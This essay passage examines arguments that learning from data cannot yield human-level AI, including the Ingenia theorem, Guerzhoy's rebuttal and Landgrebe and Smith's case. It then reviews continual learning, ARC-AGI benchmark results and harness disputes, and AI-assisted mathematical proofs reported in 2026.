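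Suppose a mushroom picker sorts mushrooms by three yes-or-no features, such as whether the cap is red. That makes eight kinds, each either edible or poisonous, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible worlds. If the picker knows whether five of the kinds are edible, eight worlds remain, one for each way of labelling the other three. Each of those three is edible in four of these worlds and poisonous in the other four, so any guess about it is right in half of them, whether the picker goes by similarity, tosses a coin or bets against past patterns.

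The arithmetic is correct, but nearly all the worlds in the average follow no simple rule. With 20 features there are about a million kinds of mushroom and 2^1,048,576 possible worlds. Fewer than 2^1,001 of these follow a rule that fits in a program of 1,000 bits or less. In almost all the others, knowing about one mushroom doesn't help predict the next, and a human picker would do no better than a machine.

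The theorems therefore have little bearing on a world that has some order. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* that whether learning from experience works is a contingent fact about the universe. Anyone who thinks it must fail in our universe needs empirical evidence, such as how fast data requirements grow in practice.

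The theorems do show that no learner is good at everything, so a successful one must have an inductive bias that suits its world. Convolutional networks, for example, combine neighbouring pixels, which helps with photographs but would not if someone shuffled every photograph's pixels in the same random way.

### The Ingenia theorem

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that creating human-like or human-level intelligence by learning from data is intractable, meaning that it is possible in principle but would take far too long in practice. The paper responds to companies that describe AGI as inevitable and close.

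Van Rooij and colleagues start their proof with a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a program that behaves like a person. Ingenia can collect random, error-free examples, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The proof also assumes that human thought is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists. They argue that if the task is intractable under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers.

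They call the task AI-by-Learning. A string of *n* bits describes each situation *s*. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the smaller set that would be human-like in situation *s*. Ingenia must find a program A, no longer than K bits, for which

Pr[A(*s*) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(*n*).

The left side is the probability that the program responds appropriately to a random situation. On the right, |Bₛ|/|B| is the probability that a random response would be appropriate, and ε(*n*) is a small margin. Ingenia's method may fail on most attempts, as long as it succeeds with some probability δ(*n*). Both ε and δ can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed *d*. The program therefore only has to do slightly better than chance. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are appropriate, *n* is 100 and the margin is 1/*n*², it has to respond appropriately 1.01% of the time,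 compared with 1% for random responses.

The proof connects this task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives random *n*-bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program labels every string correctly, or no program of that length gets more than a fraction

1/2 + 1/2^(*n*^(1−*c*))

of them right, where *c* is a constant between 0 and 1. With *n* = 100 and *c* = 0.5, the limit is about 50.1%. The solver must decide which is true.

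In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that the puzzle is NP-hard. Nobody knows a fast method for solving any NP-hard problem, and most experts believe none exists. A rule can be short and still be very hard to find. A good cipher, for example, needs only a short program, but its output looks random to anyone without the key.

Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Someone could then use it to solve the puzzle quickly:

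1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K to the program length in the puzzle.
2. Run Ingenia's method many times on the labelled strings.
3. Test each resulting program on new strings and keep the best one.
4. If it clearly beats guessing, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

If a perfect program exists, repeated runs will almost certainly produce a program that beats guessing. Even if each run had only a 1% chance of success, 500 runs would have a 99.3% chance of at least one success. If no perfect program exists, no program of the permitted length can pass the test. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore also solve an NP-hard puzzle quickly, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method can exist.

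They infer that the time and data required become astronomical as situations grow more complex. If, for example, the work doubled with each extra bit needed to describe a situation, a computer performing 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about 40,000 years for 100-bit situations and 4.5 × 10¹⁹ years for 150-bit ones, though 150 bits is only about 19 characters of text. Van Rooij and Guest write in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence* that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning.

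However, the theorem does not establish how fast the work grows. If each additional bit increased the work by only 0.01%, the growth would still be exponential, but 10,000-bit situations (about 200 words of text) would take less than three times as much work as the simplest ones. *Complexity no Bar to AI* similarly objects that arguments from computational complexity tend to ignore constant factors.

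Van Rooij and colleagues argue that chatbots are not counterexamples to the theorem, even though they often respond much as a person would. They say every existing system came from a procedure that finished in a feasible time or that its developers cut short, so it cannot have solved an intractable problem. They call such systems "decoys" that seem human only until someone tests them rigorously. They also reject building language, perception and reasoning separately, because quickly building and joining the parts would be a fast way to build the whole, which the theorem rules out.

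This explanation is hard to accept, because it implies that today's systems fail even the theorem's very low standard. Chatbots do far better than random strings of characters, which are almost never sensible replies to a question. Van Rooij and colleagues also say that AI will be wrong in exponentially many situations. That may be true, but such a system could still be very reliable. There are about 10³⁰ possible 100-bit situations, so a system that erred in one in a trillion would still be wrong in about 10¹⁸ of them.

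### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, identified the error in the argument. The reply first appeared in November 2024 and later in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem.

The problem is that the symbol D stands for two different things. In the story about Dr. Ingenia, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D can be any distribution, because the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance could come from anywhere. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on those strings, in which case it couldn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance and there would be no contradiction. The proof therefore doesn't show that human behaviour is hard to learn.

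The proof works if Ingenia's method has to succeed on every distribution, but then it shows only that some functions are too hard to learn, which theorists have known since the 1980s.

Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out things engineers have already done. The proof uses no facts about people, so replacing "AGI" with "image recognition in ImageNet" would leave the mathematics unchanged. The conclusion would then be that learning to classify ImageNet's photographs is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. A defender could object that the photographs have a fixed size, whereas the theorem is about situations that grow without limit. But people can also take in only so much at once, so human-level behaviour does not require handling situations of unlimited size.

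Van Rooij and Guest, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, treat its theorem as established and do not discuss Guerzhoy's objection. The nearest they come to answering it is a footnote allowing that AI systems may "predict or mimic human performance on well-circumscribed tasks", but not across all domains. ImageNet might count as such a task. However, the proof does not distinguish narrow tasks from general ones, and its central puzzle has only two possible answers for each string. The 2024 paper itself says the puzzle has no special connection to human cognition.

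Guerzhoy doubts that anyone can easily repair the proof, because a theorem about human behaviour needs a precise mathematical definition of that behaviour, which nobody has. Another barrier is that every real learner has an inductive bias, and the right one might make human behaviour learnable even if a blind search would take far too long. Guerzhoy accepts that researchers may never find such a bias, but nobody has proved that they can't.

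A defender might instead try to show that some part of human behaviour is as hard to learn as the puzzle. People with pen and paper can follow very complicated procedures, so the data might include the results of almost any algorithm. But if the data also include their written working, learning may become much easier. Most procedures people follow may also be close to known algorithms, and the training data could include code for those.

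Leaving out the working can make a learning task pointless. For example, a one-time pad encrypts each message with a random secret key that is used only once. Nobody can learn to predict the coded messages without the key, and failing to do so doesn't show a lack of intelligence. A repaired proof would have to use a task that is worth learning but impossible to learn from data.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced human beings, so if producing human-level minds is intractable, then either something extraordinarily unlikely happened or P = NP, which would mean fast methods exist for problems like Hirahara's after all. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the usual assumption that P ≠ NP than to believe that something so unlikely happened.

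A third possibility is that producing human minds was an easy case of an NP-hard problem, since such problems can have many easy cases. This would also explain how evolution produced them, and it is no better for the Ingenia theorem. But evolution had billions of years and did not learn from samples of human behaviour, so its success does not show that Ingenia's approach would work.

Van Rooij and colleagues are still right that calling AGI inevitable requires a method that is sure to produce it, and Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved such a method exists. Hirahara's result also adds to the no-free-lunch theorems because it applies even to worlds with short, exact rules. Premise 4 would be true of any situation whose rule was that hard to find. But if human thought is a form of computation, people have no fast general way to find such rules either, so these situations would not show that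 machines fall short of people.

### A world with no fixed distribution

Dr. Ingenia could at least draw examples from a fixed distribution. In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith deny that any such distribution exists for human language. The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, sets out their argument and criticizes it in a review, Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*

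Landgrebe and Smith argue that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human mind and brain in software, which would require a mathematical model that predicts how the brain behaves. They hold that such a model is impossible for a complex system such as the brain, and conclude that AGI is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

They give two main reasons why complex systems are unpredictable. The first is that these systems are non-ergodic, which means that averages over time and space lose essential information. Dice are ergodic, since 10,000 rolls of one die give about the same average as one roll each of 10,000 dice, and next year's rolls will look like this year's. Friendships are non-ergodic, because one remark can permanently change how two people talk to each other. The second reason is that complex systems are non-Markovian, which means that their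 next step depends on more than the last one or two. For example, someone's silence at dinner may be due to a quarrel ten years earlier.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that for language "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material". They also say that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network whose replies would suit any conversation as a whole. This claim is stronger than premise 3, because it implies that a machine could not manage even the most ordinary conversation. But Rapaport notes that by 2023 ChatGPT could arguably produce such replies, though he denies that it understood them. Transformers also have less trouble with dependence on the distant past, because they can use everything in their input, but the disagreement will probably not be about this.

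Rapaport mainly objects that AGI does not need a perfect model. Landgrebe and Smith write that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Rapaport replies that human drivers are not perfect either, so the cars only need to have fewer serious accidents than people do. Waymo's cars have had far fewer serious accidents than human drivers in the same areas, without any proof that they would always be safe.

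More detail can even make a model less useful. Rapaport gives the example of a hot-air balloonist, who has no use for the position of every atom of gas in the balloon. All models leave things out, including the ones in people's heads, yet people manage to live in a complex world. In Rapaport's view, a machine only has to come within the range of human ability, and it doesn't have to copy a brain to do so.

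Landgrebe and Smith also argue that approximations must fail because their errors grow exponentially. This growth limits long-range forecasts, such as those of the weather, but matters much less for a system that keeps checking what is happening. Even if errors double every second, a driver who looks at the road twice a second faces only 41% growth between looks.

Rapaport also disputes the word "impossible". Landgrebe and Smith claim that mathematics rules out AGI, just as it rules out a program that could decide whether any given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no such program can exist, but Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof. They argue that no *known* kind of mathematics is adequate, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg against the prospect of a new kind. Rapaport replies that physicists before Newton and Leibniz might have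 been just as pessimistic about their own subject.

Rapaport is more sympathetic to the narrower conclusion that statistical learning alone will not produce AGI. He suggests combining it with systems that use explicit rules to reason about common sense. His review came out before developers began using reinforcement learning to train language models to reason at length. The coding agents that wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck code combined a neural network with explicit rules, though not in the way he suggested.

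Landgrebe and Smith are right that human affairs have no fixed distribution, so a high test score cannot ensure that a system will still work after society changes. Passing final exams cannot ensure that a doctor will still be competent forty years later either. Doctors stay competent because they keep learning after they qualify.

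## Learning after training ends

A language model with frozen weights cannot keep learning the way a doctor does. It can still pick up new information while it works, but according to premise 5, that information will never make up for what the training data lacked.

### Learning without changing the weights

The simplest method is in-context learning, which every chatbot can do. Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In 2024, Google put a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and about 400 translated sentences into the input of its Gemini 1.5 Pro model. The model then translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that almost all the benefit language models get from the grammar book in this task comes from its example sentences, and that its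 explanations of grammar add little.

A model's input has a maximum length, called the context window. An agent that reads and writes 100,000 tokens an hour would process 50 million tokens in three months of full-time work (about 500 hours), fifty times what a million-token window can hold.

A model can get more out of the same input by reasoning at length. Given a puzzle, it can guess a rule, check the guess against each example, and try another if it fails. This brings in no outside information, but it can produce a rule the model did not have before. The reasoning modes of the leading chatbots all work this way.

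Software can also save material that no longer fits in the context window. When a conversation gets too long, a program can delete the oldest messages or, in what developers call compaction, replace them with a summary. An agent can write files and read them days later. These methods are in everyday use. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex both use compaction. Some chatbots save facts about their users between conversations.

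In 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that notes are a poor substitute for practice. He imagined a saxophone teacher who sends each pupil away after the first mistake, writes down what went wrong, and gives the notes to a new pupil who has never played. Nobody will learn to play well this way, however good the notes become. The comparison is fair for skills that people can't put into words. But some skills can be written as a computer program, which an agent can save and reuse, as the coding agents did with the Python tools they wrote for generating Brainfuck.

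### Changing the weights during use

Test-time training changes the model's weights for a single problem. Suppose a visual puzzle comes with three worked examples. A program can hide the answer to one of them and train the model to produce it from the other two. Doing this for each example gives three practice problems. Rotating and mirroring the pictures gives eight versions of each problem, or 24 in all, and swapping colours gives thousands more. After training on these by gradient descent, the model attempts the real puzzle, and the program then restores the original weights. In 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT reported that test-time training made small language models up to six times as accurate on such puzzles.

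The technique is common in puzzle competitions but not in commercial chatbots. One set of weights can serve thousands of users at once, whereas adapting the model to each user means training and storing separate changes for every one. Companies let customers fine-tune models on their own examples, but the weights are fixed again afterwards.

Continual learning would let a system keep adding to what it knows for months or years. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described the main obstacle in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to single digits and then to add two. As it learned the second set of sums, it quickly forgot the first, because both depended on the same weights. One remedy is to keep practising the old material. Another, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, is to penalize changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks. Training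 then minimizes

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)².

L_new is the loss on the new task, θᵢ* is the value of weight *i* after training on the old task, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. A weight with Fᵢ near zero can change freely. Raising λ protects old skills better but makes new ones harder to learn.

Language models also learn little from a document through ordinary training. In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT trained a language model on short passages and then asked it questions about them without showing the text. Training on a passage raised accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%. Accuracy reached 47% when the model also trained on study notes it had learned to write for itself. However, the model tended to forget earlier passages as it learned new ones.

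A critic's forum post, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, lists continual learning among six problems on which it says language models have made no progress. That seems too harsh even if continual learning means only changing a model's weights, and it leaves out what systems can learn through their context and files. But making lasting changes to the weights is still a research topic, and leading chatbots still don't update their weights as they talk to people.

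### Puzzles with a new rule each time

Chollet's ARC-AGI tests, which measure how well a system learns something new, are the best-known evidence on premise 5. In each task of the first version, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one task, the first grid of each pair contains green outlines on a black background, and the second is the same except that every black cell enclosed by green has turned yellow.

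ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, keeps the format, but its tasks take more steps to solve. In one task, a legend shows coloured shapes with different numbers of holes, and the solver has to give each of the other shapes the colour of the legend shape with the same number of holes. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's technical report on the third version, people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a task from the first version and 300 seconds for one from the second.

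Progress was slow at first. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, and most entries for the next three years used similar methods. Making language models bigger barely helped. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that GPT-4.5 scored about 10%, while Chollet said humans score above 95%. That is too high for a typical person. A survey of the field, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), puts average individual accuracy at 76% on the first version of the benchmark and 60% on the second. The often-quoted human score of 100% means only that at least one person solved each task.

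Scores rose once systems began adapting to each task. Test-time training reached 53.5% in the 2024 competition. That December, an early version of o3 scored 75.7% by reasoning at length, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. Scores then fell on the second version of the test. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 53% on the old tasks and 3% on the new ones, and treats anything below 5% as noise. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%. A forum post from that time, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, pointed out that a chart of the GPT models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 would be mostly flat. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize.

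These gains do not necessarily refute premise 5, because developers may have covered the new tasks in advance. They can train a model on millions of synthetic puzzles similar to ARC's, since a program can check the solutions. Chollet calls this "preemptive brute forcing" in a Fast Company article quoted in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*. The report *ARC-AGI-3* gives one piece of evidence for it. ARC's files represent colours by numbers, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. Google's Gemini 3 used the correct colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code.

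Much smaller systems have learned from very little data. ARC Prize gave an award to CompressARC, a network that trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It solves between 20% and 34% of the tasks in ARC-AGI-1, but only about 4% in ARC-AGI-2. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that starts from random weights and trains on the puzzles for an hour and a half. Neither system had seen millions of similar tasks, so they must have learned most of what they used while working on the puzzles.

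But solving the puzzles may not require general intelligence. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger solved 13% of ARC-AGI-2's public tasks with a program that contained no neural network. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objected that each task has a single correct answer and supplies all the necessary information, so a solver never has to explore.

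### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, requires exploration. It consists of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell, and is not told the rules or the goal. In the game ls20, for instance, the player moves a block through a maze and carries a symbol that has to match the one on a door. Stepping on certain tiles changes the symbol. Someone who presses keys at random finishes the first level about once in 355 attempts, and later levels add complications.

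The designers tried to prevent players from relying on prior knowledge. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures. The designers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as their separate solutions combined. The hidden games also differ from the 25 public ones and are harder. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two of them finished.

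The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If a good human player finishes a level in *h* actions and the AI takes *a*, the AI's score for the level is

min(1.15, *h*/*a*)².

A system that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more, and ARC Prize stops the system once it has used five times as many actions as the median person. A very low score can therefore mean either that a system never worked out the rules or that it worked them out slowly.

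When ARC-AGI-3 launched, no leading model scored above 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for the next two models. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness (the software that manages a model's memory, tools and repeated calls). It scored 99.9% with a second harness that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. According to ARC Prize, Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the game and plan moves.

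Newer models have done better still. The table combines scores from ARC Prize's results page with those in Faisal's (2026) account of its December announcements, in *ARC Prize 2026*. The results page does not list the harness for Claude Fable 5.2's higher score, but it was presumably one that preserves reasoning.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
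| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

These scores are strong evidence against the claim that language models always learn too slowly. Bouchard's main objection was that machines need far more experience than people do, but within these games the best models need less. A defender of this objection can reply that a model's training should also count as experience. That would matter under Chollet's definition, which measures a system's abilities against all the information it has had. But the games contain almost nothing that a model could have read about, so it is unclear how much its training helped.

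### The model and the software around it

The difference between the two columns has caused a dispute over what the test measures. OpenAI investigated after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result in July and found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. One picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 pictures. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

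TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticized the many reports that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

ARC Prize originally planned to use no special harness for its official scores, arguing that a general intelligence would not need help with each new kind of task. In its early tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, which showed how misleading such help can be. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of it. He accepts general settings that any customer can use if developers report the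 settings and the cost.

That seems the right place to draw the line, because keeping a model's own reasoning gives it no information about the game, and deleting that reasoning is rather like testing people who forget their plan after every move. The language model alone still lacks a memory, which the software supplies, so a sceptic can defend premise 5 for the model alone, but nobody uses it that way. If a language model that can store notes can learn what it needs, the argument no longer shows that systems built on language models will fall short of general intelligence.

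Other harnesses include more human help. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a working model of each game, stated a prediction with every batch of actions, and saved what it learned. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 85.1%, but the researchers had also given the agent 50 lines of advice on how to approach the games. High scores on public games are also weak evidence because ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

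The ARC-AGI-3 competition on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, requires systems to run without internet access on modest hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard using a compressed open-weight model on a single graphics processor. The system tested ideas about a game in short bursts of actions, then saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files to read later. Frieder had improved one version by reinforcement learning on records of earlier runs, but no version trained its weights on the test games, so everything the system learned about those games was in its context and files.

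By contrast, ARC Prize's results page lists several small models that score well on the older puzzles but close to zero in the games. Inkling 2 Small, for example, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Its low score might reflect the harness as much as the model, which is one reason ARC Prize now publishes results with both kinds of harness.

TNW reports that Astra still scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none", in the harness that preserves reasoning. Perhaps a good record of past moves is enough for it to choose the next one. But the result may instead reflect practice if OpenAI trained Astra on many similar games, since a player new to such games should need to think. ARC Prize warned in its technical report that training on lookalike games would inflate scores. If Astra was trained this way, it learned how to learn games of this type, much as Lake and Baroni's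 network learned how to learn miniature languages, and its success might not extend to other kinds of novelty.

### From small games to the open world

Ordinary life differs so much from these games that even a perfect score would not show that an agent can learn in it. In the games, nothing changes while the player thinks, the whole screen is visible, and a clear signal marks the end of each level. Most people who finish a game do so within about 20 minutes. A new manager, by contrast, may not find out for a year whether a decision was good, and may never find out why. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), which describes agents that learn a game by writing a program to simulate it, suggests extending the method to other "low-dimensional, deterministic environments", a category that excludes most workplaces.

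The report *ARC-AGI-3* gives two conditions for automating a field with today's reasoning models. The model must already know enough about the field, and the field must provide exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. An earlier report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), also concluded that leading models' reasoning was limited by the knowledge they had absorbed. Astra's result weakens the case for the first condition, because the games were designed to need so little knowledge. It does not affect the second, because completing a level gives the model exact feedback.

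Some evidence comes from richer games. OpenAI's article links to a demonstration by the researcher Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The game relies heavily on chance and written language. But it is a sequel to a game that people had written a great deal about, and the model could read explanations on the cards, so it tests adaptation to new details more than the discovery of unknown rules.

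The people who run the test do not regard Astra's result as proof of general intelligence. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, said in a comment published by OpenAI that Astra was the best model they had tested and "a meaningful step change" in how efficiently a model learns new environments. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Before any model did well, Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to work on ARC-AGI-3, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that solving the benchmark would not mean AGI had arrived, though people could be confident it hadn't while the benchmark remained unsolved.

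Chollet has long accepted that a system can adapt while it works on a problem. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025), he disputed the value of ever more pretraining, which he said had "plateaued on true generalization". The 2026 results are compatible with this view, because the systems that succeeded also used reinforcement learning, long reasoning and memory. ARC Prize still defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. According to Faisal, its next test, due in early 2027, will measure what the organizers call the "invention gap", using tasks that require coming up with a new idea rather than applying known ones.

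ARC Prize releases a harder test whenever a model succeeds, which critics sometimes call moving the goalposts. But it has said from the start that its aim is to find what people can still do and machines cannot. The pattern is awkward for both sides, because each version has lasted less time than the one before and has turned out to measure less than general intelligence.

### Learning from experience

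Richard Sutton and David Silver think that machines will have to learn much more from their own experience. Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, and Silver led the development of the Go program AlphaGo. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that human data can improve AI only up to a point, because the best of it is running out and it cannot contain discoveries that nobody has made. An AI trained to reason as people did 300 years ago might explain the world through Newtonian mechanics, but it would have to run experiments to find out where Newtonian mechanics fails.

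In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton propose agents that learn from one long stream of experience instead of short conversations. A health assistant, for example, could follow a person's sleep and exercise for years and adjust its advice based on what worked. Rewards would come from measurable results, such as resting heart rate or exam scores, rather than a person's opinion of an answer. They cite DeepMind's AlphaProof as an early example. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning.

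Their case supports premise 5 as a description of ordinary chatbots, which start each conversation almost afresh. It also gives a reason to think other systems will not have this limitation. But the proposal has difficulties. A health assistant gets very few results a year from each patient, and heart rate is only a rough measure of health. An agent that tries things out on real people can also harm them before it learns not to.

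In a 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton said that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen, so they have no goal in the world against which to judge their success. Some critics go further and argue that a model trained to imitate people cannot become a continual learner at all. For example, a programmer's brain changes over the first three months on a project as they come to know its code well. To act like this person on day 90, a network with frozen weights would have to reproduce the effect of all that learning from a record of the previous 89 days, each time it chose a token. Web text gives the network little practice at this, because it mostly records what people wrote after they had learned something.

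The argument is right about a weakness in pretraining, but developers no longer rely on imitation alone. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for taking good notes and for using them well later. Imitation can also work better than the argument implies. In 2022, Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind recorded reinforcement learning programs as they gradually improved at simple tasks, such as finding a hidden spot in a dark room. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action in these records. On new tasks of the same type, the transformer improved from one attempt to the next with its weights frozen, and needed fewer attempts than the programs it had imitated.

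So a network can learn how to learn through imitation if its training data show the whole learning process. The tasks in that study were tiny, and few records show every step a person takes while learning a job over months. ARC-AGI-3 extends the evidence to unfamiliar games that people finish in minutes. Patel's objection about the saxophone is hardest to answer for projects lasting months, because a frozen model would have to rely on its notes for nearly everything it had learned during the project.

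## New discoveries and paid work as tests of the argument

Puzzles and games measure how well a model learns, but the argument's conclusion is about what models can do in the world. Two more direct tests are whether models discover anything and whether they can do paid work. The November 2025 Forum post that gave AGI less than a 1-in-1,000 chance by 2032 claimed that models had completely failed the first test. According to the post, they had absorbed nearly everything people have written and produced trillions of tokens without one correct new idea in any academic field, and even a millionfold increase in data and computing power would probably not produce one.

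### The mathematics of 2026

A clear counterexample came about six months later, in May 2026, when AI disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years (De Toffoli and Duede, *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*). In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. OpenAI announced 377 results on 6 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

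The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that someone at dinner the night before had asked him whether a proof was still several years away.

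Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many experts believed. The hypothesis states that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of a standard type of logic puzzle grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, whatever method is used. A model that only repeated the prevailing opinion in its training data would have produced the opposite answer.

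People contributed to some of these results. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had made progress on related problems, building on a programme that two other mathematicians had started, and Buckmaster posted about it hours before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution. De Toffoli and Duede report a heated dispute about how much credit people deserved.

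The credit is clearer in other cases. Three computer scientists solved a problem that had been open for decades by publishing a faster way to find a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they had checked and simplified the result. The claim that no language model has produced a correct new idea is therefore false, but it is harder to say what kind of new ideas these are.

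### Old and new parts of one proof

The Riemann proof is hard to examine for an answer because it consists of about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". The proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI released on 23 November, are easier to examine because each came with an ordinary paper.

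The determinant and the permanent each reduce a square table of numbers to one number. For a table with *a* and *b* in the first row and *c* and *d* in the second, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both add up a huge number of products, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. Because of these minus signs, adding a multiple of one row to another leaves the determinant unchanged. Repeating this step turns most of the table into zeros, which makes the determinant easy to compute. A table with 100 rows takes about 333,000 multiplications. This method does not work for permanents, and the best known method takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰, for a table of the same size.

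In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that permanents are hard for everyone and not just for people who have missed a shortcut. More exactly, no fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³ or *n*⁵⁰, is enough additions and multiplications for a table with *n* rows. Anthropic's proof shows that the number must be at least

2^(*c* (log *n*)^(4/3)) = *n*^(*c* (log *n*)^(1/3)),

where *c* is some positive constant and the logarithm is to base 2. The exponent on the right keeps growing. If *c* were 1, the bound would be *n*² for 256 rows, *n*³ for 134 million rows and *n*⁴ for about 18 quintillion. It grows very slowly, but it eventually passes any fixed power, which is all the conjecture requires.

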